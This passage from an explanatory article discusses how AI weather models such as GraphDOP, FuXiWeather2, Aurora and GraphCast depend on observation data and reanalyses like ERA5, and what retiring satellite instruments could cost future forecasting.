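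Training data and live input also differ even without an upgrade. Many developers train on ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF produced by running one fixed version of its software over decades of old observations. In live use, the model's input comes from the current software. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes a model for forecasts several weeks ahead that was trained on ERA5 and then on a mixture that included operational analyses, so that it can start from either. This matters particularly for that model because it predicts departures from normal, and it calculates normal from its own forecasts of past periods. If the past and present analyses differed by half a degree, the difference could appear in the forecast as unusual weather.

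GraphDOP avoids both problems because it uses no analysis in training or operation. But its developers must handle every new or aging instrument themselves, which the conventional system would otherwise do.

### Are observations worth more or less with AI?

Some researchers argue that AI makes observations more valuable. Boucher and colleagues point out that many AI models with different designs reach about the same skill when trained on the same ERA5 data. They cite an estimate that better forecasting models could extend useful forecasts by one to two days, while better starting conditions could add four to five days. ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations. If AI can learn from the rest, instruments that contribute little today could become important.

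The opposing view is that AI models tolerate gaps well. FuXiWeather2 uses fewer kinds of observations than ECMWF's main conventional system, yet it had lower errors in 85% of comparisons over ten days, measured against ERA5. It can also recover when started without a usable picture of the atmosphere. Xu and colleagues allowed it ten days to reach a steady state. However, its analyses were less accurate than ECMWF's at high altitudes, which Xu and colleagues think may be due to a shortage of observations there.

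The two views conflict less than they seem to, because tolerance describes the average effect of losing one source while many remain, while a source's value depends on what the others can't supply. For example, microwave images of a strengthening hurricane may have no substitute for several hours, even if losing them hardly changes the global score.

How much an observation matters may also depend on the model. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) reports a test that added data instead of withholding it. The researchers let four AI models run freely for 30 days, then repeatedly inserted temperature data for another 30 and measured how well each model inferred the winds and other conditions. Two large general-purpose models, Aurora and Prithvi WxC, responded most strongly to the new data, and GraphCast responded least. A weather agency's decision about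 which satellites to keep might therefore depend on which model it used.

Ending a source also does delayed harm that denial experiments don't measure, because they only remove the source from a model that has already been trained. Future models will have no new examples from the instrument. If a similar instrument is launched ten years later, developers will have to rely on old records, simulations or a few months of new data to train their models to use it.
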